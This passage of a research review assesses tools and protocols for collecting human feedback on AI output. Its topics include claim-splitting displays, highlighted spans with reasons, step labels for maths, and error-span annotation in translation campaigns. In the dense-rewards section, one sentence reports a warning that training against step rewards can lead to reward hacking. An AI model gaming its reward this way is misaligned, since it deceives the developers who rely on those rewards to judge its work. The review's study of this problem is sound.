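"Accuracy" here also meant only that a choice matched the preference recorded in HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. If those crowdworkers had preferred a persuasive answer with a false claim in it, a participant who used DxHF to catch the falsehood and chose the other answer would have been scored as inaccurate. This is plausible, since Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) point out in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* that Anthropic's own researchers agreed poorly with its crowdworkers.

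Shi and colleagues count it as an advantage that DxHF brought people's choices closer to the consensus. This helps a developer who wants to know what most people prefer, but it could hinder scalable oversight, where the majority may be wrong.

The researchers also excluded questions that required specialist knowledge, including "What is a logical fallacy?", and pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words. Raters may need the most help with these kinds of comparison. The researchers acknowledge that DxHF suits factual or practical comparisons better than judgements of tone, style or coherence. One participant warned that users might never read the text as a whole.

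### Which part of the display helped

To find out which features mattered, Shi and colleagues gave 36 other people three versions of DxHF, with three comparisons in each. Accuracy was 66.7 per cent with the full version, 65.7 per cent without the links and 63 per cent without the fading. Participants also rated the full version most useful, at 4.31 out of 5, compared with 3.94 without the links and 3.81 without the fading. This difference in ratings was statistically significant.

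The researchers report no such test for accuracy, and the differences are tiny. Each version received 108 judgements, so the percentages correspond to 72 accurate choices with both links and fading, 71 without the links and 68 without the fading. Every version split the answers into claims, so the experiment can't show how much the splitting contributed.

Before the crowd study, the researchers tested the idea on simulated raters. GPT-4o scored the helpfulness of answers in 50 pairs, either as whole texts or claim by claim. The simulated rater then chose between the answers using the Bradley-Terry model, which multiplied the difference between their scores by β, a number that sets how reliably the rater follows the scores. The choice is random at β = 0 and almost always follows the scores at β = 10. Claims with both fading and linking gave the best results overall. When β was below 2, every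 version that used claims beat the whole texts. Shi and colleagues take this as support for the principle that decomposition helps unreliable judges.

The advantage at low β may have a simpler explanation. Shi and colleagues say they average the claim scores, but their printed formula adds them. Suppose GPT-4o scores one whole answer 0.8 and the other 0.7. With β = 1, the simulated rater picks the better answer 52 per cent of the time. If each answer has ten claims with those same scores, the totals are 8 and 7, and the rater picks the better answer 73 per cent of the time, only because the numbers are larger. If the researchers did add the scores, this alone could explain much of the advantage.

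Even with averaged scores, the simulation could not show whether a layout helps people notice flaws, because GPT-4o, unlike a human reader, doesn't get bored or lose its place partway through an answer. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people read selectively and their simulated raters did not, and give this as a reason for running the crowd study.

### Whether a layout helps people find errors

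*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to what a critic does, in which 125 people checked solutions to school maths problems. Each person saw ten solutions in one of four layouts, judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, identified the faulty step. The errors were known in advance and came from an existing dataset with nine types, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a mistaken unit.

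People who saw ordinary text detected 73.5 per cent of the errors. The rate was 80.6 per cent with a layout that revealed the written solution one step at a time, 82.5 per cent with lines of simplified computer code, and 85.6 per cent with a diagram that connected the quantities. People were also faster with the diagram, taking 58 seconds per solution compared with 65 for ordinary text.

These results are the best evidence here that layout affects whether people notice errors, because the researchers knew where the errors were and participants had to locate them. However, all three new layouts also put a summary of the problem beside the solution and gave each quantity its own colour, so the comparison with plain text can't separate the effects of these aids from those of the step-by-step display, the code or the diagram. The solutions also had only four to seven steps, each of which a reader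 could check with arithmetic. The results may not apply to tasks such as checking a summary for omissions, where there is no faulty step to find.

More context does not necessarily lead raters to mark more errors. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared error marks on translations that raters saw as segments, as whole documents, or as deliberately incoherent documents. Raters marked an average of 2.36, 2.31 and 2.37 errors respectively, and in the incoherent documents they didn't mark more errors near the breaks. These results suggest that raters can see a whole document and still judge it piece by piece, although the counts don't show whether they marked the same errors in each condition.

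A display can also add an AI's evidence as well as rearrange the text. In *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023), for example, highlighting translation differences raised raters' recall.

### A new screen for comparing summaries

Gooding and colleagues at Google found that raters don't always use the aids a new interface offers. They studied six trained raters who had spent at least six months choosing the best of five summaries of each article. After interviewing the raters about problems with the old screen, the researchers made the text easier to read and added a feature that highlighted every occurrence of a word the rater selected, in both the article and the summaries.

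The raters judged summaries of 500 documents in each interface, with three raters per document. Average agreement on the best summary, measured by kappa, fell from 0.59 with the old interface to 0.46 with the new one. It had recovered to 0.52 by the last 100 annotations, which suggests that agreement fell partly because the raters were unfamiliar with the new interface.

The new interface also changed the task. Raters ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked instead of choosing one. Gooding and colleagues think this required more mental effort, and it also took longer. The study therefore can't show whether the new layout or the ranking lowered agreement.

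All six raters said that the highlighting was useful, but one never used it and another selected 509 words. Gooding and colleagues suspect that raters may have praised the feature because the company employed them. Records of what people do in a tool are therefore better evidence than their opinions of it. The rater who never highlighted anything was the only one whose average agreement with the others did not fall; it rose from 0.44 to 0.46. But this person had agreed with the others least at the start, and one rater is too few to show that highlighting caused the decline in agreement.

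The records also showed that how often raters changed their first choice was related to how well they agreed. A tool could therefore log these changes as a sign of a difficult comparison, and a developer could ask for written reasons only in those cases.

### Four formats for the same texts

*Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, a study by Popp, Keck and colleagues at the German research organisation Fraunhofer, varied the format in which raters gave their judgments. Twenty people, five per format, judged the same eight answers to a question about a short notice on listening tests, using ten criteria that included honesty, completeness and readability. Four models each supplied one good and one bad answer.

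| Format | What raters did | Average time | Models from best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scored each text from 1 to 5 on ten criteria | 26 minutes | GPT-4, Llama, Luminous, Mistral |
| Criterion | Answered yes, no or "I don't know" on ten criteria for each text | 33 minutes | GPT-4, Llama, Luminous, Mistral |
| Best-worst | Picked the best and worst of four texts, for two criteria only | 38 minutes | GPT-4, Mistral, Llama, Luminous |
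| A/B | Compared all 28 pairs of texts on ten criteria | 61 minutes | GPT-4, Luminous, Llama, Mistral |

GPT-4 came first in every format, but the order of the other models varied. The best-worst order in the table follows the published scores, although Popp and colleagues write in their text that Mistral came last in that format too. Five raters per format are too few to compare the models, as the researchers acknowledge, and each format had different raters.

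The raters' complaints are more informative about how the formats affected noticing flaws. Some people in the A/B group found the texts so repetitive that they began to skim, which makes flaws easier to miss. People in the rating group were annoyed at having to scroll between the text and the questions. This problem came from the page layout rather than the rating format, since the criterion and best-worst pages put their questions in one compact grid. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of format and layout.

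Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues, in *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, report further problems from the same pre-registered study. Most raters struggled to find the definitions of the criteria, which appeared only when they hovered over a small icon. Clicking the icon sent them to the top of the page. Raters who did not use the definitions at first found them only after the experimenter explained how, and until then they may have judged "honesty" by their own idea of it.

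### More words in the comment box

Every page had an optional comment box, but raters left comments on only 18 per cent of pages. They often told the researchers their comments aloud and wrote them down only when reminded that they could.

Mertsiotaki and colleagues then redesigned the rating page and tested it on five new people. They put the original notice and the AI's answer side by side and kept both visible during scrolling. They also added an introduction, made the definitions easier to open, and gathered all the scales into one grid. In the new instruction beside the comment box, they asked raters only for the reasons for their decisions.

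The response rate in the comment boxes rose by 130 per cent, and participants wrote an average of 177 words, up from 52. The researchers report that participants also spent an average of 16 minutes longer on the ratings, although the times listed for each page add up to a difference of about 14 minutes. Much of the extra time went into writing comments. The new instruction alone may well have caused this, regardless of the layout.

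The researchers also see signs of better ratings, but these are weak. Inter-rater agreement rose from 0.965 to 0.975 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was bound to be high because some of the bad answers were gibberish, including one that consisted of the letters A to E. Raters chose the middle score in 33 of 400 ratings, down from 59. But the redesign also changed the labels on the scales, which could have made the middle score less attractive.

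Nobody checked whether the longer comments were accurate, specific or about anything important. The other experiments did not assess the quality of written comments either; they measured choices, scores, marks or located errors. Layout slightly increased agreement with earlier raters and helped raters find more errors in short maths solutions, but no experiment has yet shown that it improves written critiques. Researchers could test this by planting flaws in the answers that DxHF displays, asking raters to explain each choice, and counting how many of the flaws they mention with and without the linked claims.

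## Training experiments with feedback on marked passages

If raters' marks on a text carry more usable information than a ranking or a general comment, a model trained on those marks should improve more. Researchers can therefore compare feedback tools indirectly when they have no list of reference flaws. However, a gain could come from better feedback or from the way the researchers converted it into training data, as with the Apple team's training on designers' feedback.

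### Highlights with ticked reasons

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, collected anchored feedback on long written answers. They had GPT-4.1 write demanding questions about Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. One was a request for a staff training programme inspired by a restaurant review. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, then wrote two answers to each question with the source document in its prompt.

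In a pilot, three raters highlighted passages they liked or disliked in 100 answers and explained each mark in a phrase or sentence. The researchers sorted the explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, such as a factual error, wordiness or a lack of depth. Whenever four new raters highlighted a passage, a window opened with these reasons as checkboxes. They ticked every reason that applied and could add their own. After marking both answers in a pair, they chose the better one.

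The finished dataset covers 277 answers. On average, raters marked 4.7 disliked and 0.5 liked passages per answer and ticked 3.8 reasons per passage. Dividing the total number of highlighted words by the number of highlights gives an average of about 79 words, so raters were usually marking passages closer in length to a paragraph than a phrase.

Raters took 455 seconds to mark and compare a pair of answers, and 419 seconds to compare a pair without marking it. The extra 36 seconds is surprisingly little time for making about ten highlights and ticking 40 boxes, so raters must have saved time elsewhere. Marking flaws as they read may have left them less to work out when they chose a winner. CH-Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that people comparing two long answers already have to read carefully and reason about what they prefer.

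### One answer, several training pairs

The researchers had Llama, rather than the raters, revise the answers. They gave the model its own answer, the source document and one rater's marks and reasons. They told it to fix one disliked passage at a time, from left to right, and to write out the whole answer after each edit. It could change words outside the marked passage if the fix required it. A program compared successive versions, and the researchers regenerated any sequence in which one step made several edits.

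An invented example, based on a shortened version of the museum answer, shows how this works. Llama writes:

> Entry costs £9 per pupil. Bags go in the cloakroom.

A rater highlights "£9" and ticks the box for a factual error. The rater then highlights the second sentence, ticks the box for unnecessary content, and adds that the booking rule matters more. Llama's first edit gives:

> Entry costs £6 per pupil. Bags go in the cloakroom.

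Its second edit gives:

> Entry costs £6 per pupil. School groups must book two weeks ahead.

The researchers treat each version as better than the one before it, so two marks produce two preference pairs.

Two answers that Llama writes independently may differ in almost every sentence, and a preference label favours everything in the winner, including its faults. Stepwise pairs differ mainly in the words that Llama edited. This matters for direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the pairs. For a better answer w and a worse answer l, DPO minimises

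loss = −log σ(β[log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))])

Here p is the probability the model gives to an answer during training, p₀ is the probability it gave before training, β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). An answer's log-probability is a sum over its words, so the words before an edit contribute equally to both terms and cancel out. Training then acts on the edit and whatever follows it.

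Training can also fail when the two texts in a pair are very similar. CH-Wang and colleagues found that DPO on stepwise edits could ruin the model, so they tried four loss functions with each kind of pair and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. DPO did best for ordinary pairs, and a variant called APO-down did best for every kind of rewrite.

### How the trained models compared

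Four people made 263 comparisons between seven models' answers to 40 new prompts. The table shows the resulting Elo ratings. Each interval is for the difference between a model's rating and the top model's, not for the rating itself.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo | Difference from the top model, 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 |
| Finished rewrites, as examples to imitate | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 |
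| Ordinary preference pairs | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| Original answer and first edit | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Original answer and finished rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
| Sample of stepwise edits | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | – |

The gap of 169 points between the model trained on ordinary pairs and the one trained on all the stepwise edits means that people would prefer the second model's answer about 73 per cent of the time, with an interval from 51 to 81 per cent. It is therefore fairly clear that people prefer the second model, but not how strongly. An automatic judge based on GPT-4 compared every pair of models on 138 prompts and estimated the gap at 253 points, with an interval from 207 to 291.

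Stepwise editing may add little. The model trained on original answers and finished rewrites scored only 22 points less than the top model, well within the margin of error, and a developer could produce such rewrites in a single pass. The number of pairs also seems to matter little, because training on a sample of 277 stepwise edits worked almost as well as training on all 1,303. CH-Wang and colleagues take this to suggest that marking one passage per answer might be enough. That would greatly reduce raters' work, but the sampled edits came from answers that raters had marked in full.

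### The missing comparison with general comments

This study compares ranking with anchored feedback followed by an AI rewrite. It does not isolate the effect of anchoring, because no group of raters wrote only general comments. A rater who wrote "the price is wrong and the booking rule is missing" as a general comment might have given Llama enough to write the same improved answer.

The raters ticked reasons that applied to each answer as a whole, and could write others, but the researchers left these out of the rewriting instructions. The researchers could build a rough version of the missing group by having Llama rewrite the answers from those reasons alone. It would be rough because the raters had already marked passages, which may have helped them notice what they then said about the whole answer. A fair test needs separate raters who never see a highlighting tool.

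The experiment also lacked a group in which Llama rewrote its answers without any human feedback, which would have shown how much it improves them on its own. Llama had instructions to find and fix formatting errors at every step, whatever the rater had marked, so some of the gain could come from those fixes. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) included such a control, comparing two-stage rewrites made with and without users' feedback. The judge preferred rewrites with feedback to a simpler baseline, but preferred the two-stage rewrites made without feedback to those made with it. However, feedback raised the share of edits that improved the content and not just the style, so a judge's preference may not reflect what the feedback contributed.

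The ordinary-pairs model also skipped the first training stage, in which the other preference models learned to imitate finished rewrites, because ordinary pairs had no such rewrites. Skipping it probably explains little of the gap, since imitation alone barely changed Llama's rating, but imitation could have prepared the other models for the next stage in a way that this rating does not reflect.

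Researchers who train on general critiques have mostly used different data and models from CH-Wang's. *EnGRICH*, for example, uses 60,000 preference pairs. Of these, 12,000 also have critiques derived from human feedback and come from the data that Wang and colleagues released with their study of AI judges. Comparing such results with CH-Wang's would not isolate the effect of the format, because the questions, models and training methods also differ.

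### Missed flaws or real disagreement

CH-Wang and colleagues had all four raters mark the same 100 items to measure agreement. Agreement was moderate on which answer was better, with a kappa of 0.47, but negligible on the exact passages and reasons. The researchers attribute the negligible agreement to omissions rather than conflicting judgments. The raters had not been asked to mark every flaw, so a rater may have left out a mark that they would have accepted as reasonable if shown it.

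Agreement could be very low just because raters leave some passages they would object to unmarked. If an answer has 20 passages that a reasonable person might object to, and two raters each mark five of them at random, they will share 5 × 5 / 20 = 1.25 marks on average, even if each would endorse everything the other marked. Raters also start and end their highlights in different places, which removes most of the remaining exact matches, particularly when a typical highlight is 79 words long.

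But the low figure could also come from conflict, since one rater may call a paragraph useless while another finds it helpful and leaves it unmarked. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by showing each rater the others' highlights and reasons, and asking whether each describes a real flaw. If raters accepted most of the highlights, that would suggest they had left out flaws they recognized when shown them, while frequent rejection would suggest conflict. The researchers would need to include some false marks, such as a "factual error" on a correct sentence, to catch raters who agree with everything. It would be easier to check the existing data for passages that one rater liked and another disliked, but with only one liked passage for every two answers, few such clashes could occur.

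Agreement should also rise if the tool tells raters which flaw to mark. In onPanda, a correction tool from the Chinese company StepFun, raters look for the first unacceptable token (a word or part of a word). In *onPanda*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected four independent annotations of each of 21 image descriptions. Two raters chose exactly the same place in 31 per cent of comparisons, against 0.2 per cent expected by chance, and came within four tokens of each other in 44 per cent. When they chose the same place, they picked the same replacement 69 per cent of the time. This fits the view that much disagreement over spans comes from raters' freedom to choose among flaws. That freedom cannot explain all the disagreement, since more than half the comparisons still differed by over four tokens when everyone was looking for the first problem.

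Whether other people would accept a rater's marks matters for training because each of CH-Wang's rewrites follows one rater's marks. If they would, combining marks from several raters adds coverage, but if they would reject them, some of the training pairs teach the model one person's taste.

### Rewards for individual sentences

CH-Wang's method uses marks to produce better answers, while an older approach uses them to place rewards inside an answer. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model gives one score after the last word, and the training algorithm has to estimate which earlier words raised or lowered it. With a dense reward, the model receives scores at several points in the answer.

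Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, built three reward models from human marks on answers to factual questions. One detected irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent parts of sentences, one detected sentences with false or unverifiable facts, and one scored the whole answer for missing information. When a segment ended at a given word, training added the segment's score at that word:

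reward = sum of (weight × score) for each segment ending there − penalty for drifting from the original model

The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The relevance and fact models gave +1 for an acceptable segment and −1 for a faulty one. In the museum example, "Entry costs £9 per pupil" is relevant but false, so it would score 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The correct sentence about opening hours would score 0.8. The missing booking rule would lower the completeness score at the end.

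The researchers chose these units partly because, in 300 answers that two people had marked, agreement was low on exact boundaries but reasonably high on whether a given sentence contained a factual error. They therefore used the marks only to decide which segments were faulty. A developer who does the same gains little by making raters place boundaries carefully.

The same workers also supplied ordinary preferences. Marking the errors in one answer and comparing four answers each took about six minutes per question. Wu, Hu and colleagues then trained T5-large, a small language model from Google, on each kind of feedback. The model trained on marks made fewer errors of relevance and fact than the model trained on preferences. Its answers were more complete in 19.5 per cent of comparisons and less complete in 9.5 per cent.

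When workers judged overall quality, the result was much closer. They preferred the model trained on marks in 30.5 per cent of cases and the other model in 24.5 per cent, and rated the rest as ties. If this comparison used the same 200 examples as the rest of the human evaluation, the split was 61 to 49, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The workers also marked errors using the same categories that were used to set the rewards, which favours the model trained to avoid those errors.

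When the researchers removed the reward for the relevance category, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 words or word pieces, because the model copied large parts of the source passages. Without the reward for facts, it gave short answers and made things up. If a tool gives raters no way to report a flaw, that flaw may therefore get worse during training, because the other rewards can push the model towards it.

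A separate experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing the effect of position alone. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write less toxic text, using an automatic toxicity scorer and no new human feedback. One version received a single score at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the full text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the text's toxicity before that sentence was added minus its toxicity afterward. If toxicity went from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.7, and stayed there, the three sentences would earn −0.1, −0.6 and 0. These add up to −0.7, which differs from the single score of 0.3 only by a constant. The two versions therefore receive almost the same total information about the text, but the sentence rewards also identify which sentences added toxicity. Average worst-case toxicity over four samples fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the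 single score and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards.

### Labels for steps in mathematics

Mathematical solutions suit this kind of feedback because they already come in steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had people label steps written by a version of GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions and trained a reward model to predict whether each step was correct. They scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities for its steps, so one step with a low probability gives the whole solution a low score. For example, nine steps with a probability of 0.95 and one with 0.1 give a score of about 0.06.

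The researchers used step labels only up to the first error in each solution. For a wrong solution, an outcome label already indicates that there is a mistake, so the step labels add only the location of the first one. This makes the study a good test of how much knowing the location helps a reward model. When used to pick the best of many solutions to each problem, the model trained on step labels chose a correct one for 78.2 per cent of problems from a standard test, clearly beating a model trained on outcomes.

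The two large models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with smaller models, in which the large step-trained model supplied all the labels and only the kind of label varied. The models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. These labels came from an AI that had learned from people, so the test leaves out the difficulties human raters have. Earlier work by Uesato and colleagues had found that the two kinds of label led to similar final performance on primary-school problems, so the benefit may depend on how hard the task is. Lightman's team also did not train the model that wrote the solutions; they only improved the choice among its attempts.

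Human step labels were expensive, especially where raters needed expertise, so researchers found ways to replace them. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common method in which a model continues a solution many times from each step. If eight of ten attempts succeed from step four but only one of ten from step five, step five probably contains a mistake. *PRO-Step* (2026) cites later reward models that write out their reasons before labelling a step, so the process again includes a written critique, now from an AI. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with programmed checks that need no step labels.

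Dense rewards also brought problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that step-level reward models often fail on harder mathematics, where they do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that training a model directly against step rewards can lead to reward hacking.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) still uses human marks to train coding agents, which work through a series of user requests in a session. People label the agent's work on each request as good or bad, and training makes good work more likely and bad work less likely. Each marked "span" is a whole response, so the marks are much coarser than highlighted phrases.

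### Turning written critiques into marks

Raters may not need to mark passages if a program can work out which words a written critique refers to. In *TEXT2GRAD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o critique an output and then quote the phrases it had praised or faulted. They scored each token +1 in praised phrases, −1 in faulted phrases and 0 elsewhere. They then trained a smaller model to produce such critiques and quotations, and used the resulting token scores as rewards for training Llama models.

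The method beat training with a single score on several tasks. On code, the trained model solved an average of 66.1 per cent of problems at the first attempt, compared with 62.5 per cent for the single-score version. When GPT-4o marked phrases without first reasoning and writing a critique, the trained model solved 59.2 per cent, fewer than the 61.1 per cent it solved before training. This suggests that badly chosen marks can do harm, and that explaining a problem first may help to locate it. The main experiments used an AI critic, so they did not test whether people would also mark better after writing their reasons.

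One comparison used human feedback, on summaries of Reddit posts. Training with that feedback scored 0.286 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, against 0.291 with GPT-4o's feedback and 0.262 with a single score. The researchers conclude that their critiques produce more precise spans than natural human annotation, but a gap of 0.005 on one dataset is very weak evidence for that. Marking more of the text did not help. The phrase marks covered about 30 per cent of tokens, and labels on about 70 per cent scored only 0.196.

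Wang and colleagues also calculate how much the position of feedback should matter. Their algorithm passes each reward back to earlier tokens, typically shrinking it by 5 per cent per token. A penalty at the end of a text therefore reaches a mistake 20 tokens earlier at 36 per cent (0.95²⁰) of its strength, whereas a penalty on the mistake itself keeps its full strength. They say that placing the penalty on the mistake makes feedback nearly three times more effective for early mistakes. But training on the summaries converged only 22 per cent faster, so the calculation is a poor guide to the actual benefit.

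Omissions are still hard to handle by marking passages. In one example, GPT-4o criticized a summary for leaving out a character's worry about having a manuscript rejected, and marked the phrases "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as poor. Its instructions allowed it to mark phrases that more important content could replace, so the criticism of a missing fact became a penalty on those two phrases. The model being trained learns to avoid them, but the marks don't show it what to write instead.

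### Formats compared in 2026

The onPanda study seems to be the closest recent work has come to directly comparing feedback formats. Three professional annotators worked on 21 image descriptions with three tools, in a rotating order. With one tool they ranked four descriptions, with another they edited a description until it was good enough, and with onPanda they corrected the first bad token. After each correction in onPanda, the model rewrote the rest of the description, and the annotator read on to the next problem.

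| Format | Median time | Mean time | Prompts with a usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking four answers | 336 seconds | 684 seconds | 11 of 21 |
| Editing by hand | 681 seconds | 711 seconds | 21 of 21 |
| Correcting tokens | 330 seconds | 516 seconds | 21 of 21 |

Yang and colleagues attribute part of the time onPanda saves to the way it handles repeated errors. If a description calls a trapezium a triangle five times, an editor has to find all five, while an onPanda user corrects the first and the model usually keeps to the correction afterwards. GPT-5.5 preferred the onPanda answers most often. When people compared them with the hand-edited answers, they chose onPanda's 54.8 per cent of the time, which is little better than chance with so few prompts.

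Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the three tools differed in more than format. Only onPanda coloured each token by the probability the model had assigned it, and one annotator used the colours to decide where to look first. This might speed up the search for errors in low-probability tokens but draw attention away from errors in high-probability ones. None of the tools asked for general comments. The researchers have not yet tested whether models improve when trained on the corrections.

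## Evaluation campaigns in which raters mark errors in text

Many of the experiments on feedback tools involved a few dozen people or a few hundred outputs. Machine translation researchers have collected human judgements of AI output for longer and on a larger scale. Each year since 2006, the organisers of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) have had people judge competing systems' translations of the same texts. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) describes how the method changed. At first, raters scored translations for accuracy and fluency. From 2008 they ranked translations against each other, and from 2017 they gave each one an overall score from 0 to 100. These scores are quick to collect, but they vary a lot between raters and don't show what is wrong with a translation, so researchers increasingly had raters mark errors as well.

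The campaigns are run to rank translation systems rather than to collect critiques, but their records also show how many errors raters mark and how much that number depends on the tool and the rater.

### One sentence under three protocols

Suppose a German version of the museum's notice reads, "Schulgruppen müssen zwei Wochen im Voraus buchen und ihre Taschen in der Garderobe lassen." This means that school groups must book two weeks ahead and leave their bags in the cloakroom. An AI translates it as:

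> School groups must book two days ahead and let their bags.

The translation changes two weeks to two days, uses "let" instead of "leave", and omits the cloakroom. A rater could evaluate it under any of three protocols: Direct Assessment, which collects only an overall score; Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM); or Error Span Annotation (ESA).

| Protocol | What the rater enters | Score |
|---|---|---|
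| Direct Assessment | A position on a slider | Perhaps 40 out of 100 |
| MQM | "two days": mistranslation, major; "let": grammar, minor; missing text: omission, minor | −5 − 1 − 1 = −7 |
| ESA | The same three marks and severities without the categories, then a position on a slider | Perhaps 40 out of 100, chosen after marking |

The usual MQM formula subtracts five points for each major error and one for each minor error. If the rater decided that the missing cloakroom was a major error rather than a minor one, the score would fall from −7 to −11. The total also depends on length, since repeating a text along with its errors doubles the penalty. A single mistake can count twice even in a short sentence. In one example from Kocmi and colleagues, a wrong German verb also required a different auxiliary verb, so the rater marked both words.

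To avoid these problems, ESA ranks systems by the raters' own overall scores. Raters mark the errors first because Kocmi and colleagues expected this to make raters consider every error when choosing a score.

Kocmi and colleagues set up both marking protocols so that raters can also mark omissions. The tool prints the word "missing" after each translation, and raters highlight it if the translation leaves something out. The museum rater who had nowhere to attach a comment about the booking rule could have attached it to such a marker.

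### The 2024 comparison of ESA and MQM

Kocmi and colleagues compared the protocols on English-to-German translations from WMT's 2023 campaign, produced by 12 systems and one human translator. They selected 207 segments, roughly a paragraph each, from 74 documents. Eight bilingual speakers used ESA, ten translators hired through a different company repeated the ESA run, and ten professionals used MQM. No one used more than one protocol.

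The MQM raters already had experience with its categories and earned twice the hourly wage of the ESA raters. The ESA raters needed only a short tutorial, in which they had to mark and score six practice translations correctly. The median time per segment, averaged across raters, was 34 seconds with ESA and 49 with MQM. With all segments pooled, the medians were 29 and 38 seconds.

ESA ranked the systems as well as MQM did. The 13 sets of translations make 78 pairs, and each protocol ordered 94.9 per cent of them the same way as WMT's original MQM campaign, which the researchers treated as the standard. Overall scores from WMT raters who had not marked errors matched that standard less well. Scores calculated from the ESA marks with the MQM formula also matched it less well, which suggests that raters' overall scores contained information that their marks lacked.

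Kocmi and colleagues conclude that ESA raters also agree with each other more than MQM raters do, but the evidence is mixed. Scores from the two ESA groups had a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.28 between the new MQM run and the original campaign, but the two MQM groups used different tools and saw the translations in a different order. When the same people repeated their task two months later, ESA scores were more consistent on ordinary correlation (0.40 against 0.19), while MQM scores were more consistent on a measure of rank order (0.21 against 0.15).

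The researchers also planted errors by replacing part of some translations with random words, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." ESA raters gave the damaged version a lower score 86 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for MQM. But they marked the random words only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for MQM. Kocmi and colleagues consider missed errors less important for ESA, because raters can lower the score without marking anything. That is reasonable if the aim is to rank systems, but it is a serious loss for a developer who wants critiques, because raters left no record of where an obvious error was almost half the time. The difference may not be due to the protocol, since the MQM raters had more practice at marking errors.

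### Raters matter more than the protocol

The first ESA group marked 0.45 errors per segment, and the second marked 1.00 with the same tool. The new MQM group marked 0.53, while the MQM raters in WMT's original campaign had marked 3.37, more than six times as many. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the gap between the MQM groups mainly to the raters, although the differences in tool and order may have contributed.

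Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) later found a similar gap with ESA in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, which re-evaluated English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 campaign. One group of in-house evaluators repeated the ESA ratings. A second group of 13 professional translators, who had passed tests and interviews, used a new protocol called RATE, which has more severity levels and fewer categories than MQM.

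| Translations | Protocol and raters | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2023 | ESA, bilingual speakers | 0.45 |
| | ESA, translators | 1.00 |
| | MQM, new run | 0.53 |
| | MQM, original campaign | 3.37 |
| English to Russian, 2024 | ESA, original campaign | 0.65 |
| | ESA, in-house evaluators | 3.34 |
| | RATE, selected translators | 4.66 |

The in-house evaluators marked five times as many errors as the original raters, using nearly the same protocol. Better-qualified translators, using a different protocol, marked only 40 per cent more than the in-house evaluators. These differences are partly due to time, as the original raters typically spent 34 seconds on a segment, the in-house evaluators about two and a half minutes, and the translators more than six minutes.

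The two ESA set-ups were not quite identical, though Popov and colleagues describe them that way. Their evaluators saw eight translations of each segment together and had extra examples of major and minor errors in Russian. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, whose translation system was one of the eight, though this affects their rankings more than their error counts.

The additional marks seem to carry information about the translations rather than being random nitpicks. Scores calculated from the original marks divided the eight sets of translations into four statistically distinct groups, while the in-house evaluators' marks produced five and the translators' marks separated all eight. Random additional marks should have made the systems harder to tell apart. However, a shared dislike of some system's style could also separate it from the rest.

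If a study gives each tool to a different group of people, which Apple's did not, it is easy to mistake gaps this large for an effect of the tool.

### Changes to ESA in 2025 and 2026

ESA is now the normal protocol for WMT. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional raters judged 60 systems in the 2025 campaign. They used ESA for every language pair that people evaluated except English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, for which they used MQM. Because systems had become so good, the organisers used a program to choose news articles, speech and social media posts that would be hard to translate.

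Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, then revised the protocol in two ways. They first improved the instructions and tutorial, and replaced the continuous slider with five-point steps and a description of each score range. A score between 45 and 60, for instance, means that the translation conveys the main ideas but needs substantial revision. In a small test on English-to-Japanese translations, raters marked 3.5 errors per segment with the revised version and 2.8 with the old one. The average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, but annotation took about 16 seconds longer per segment.

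The second change was to show several translations side by side. Zouhar and colleagues expected this to save reading time and help raters find errors, because a mistake in one translation might alert them to a similar mistake in another. In a larger test, showing three translations instead of one cut the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and differences between raters' scores fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points.

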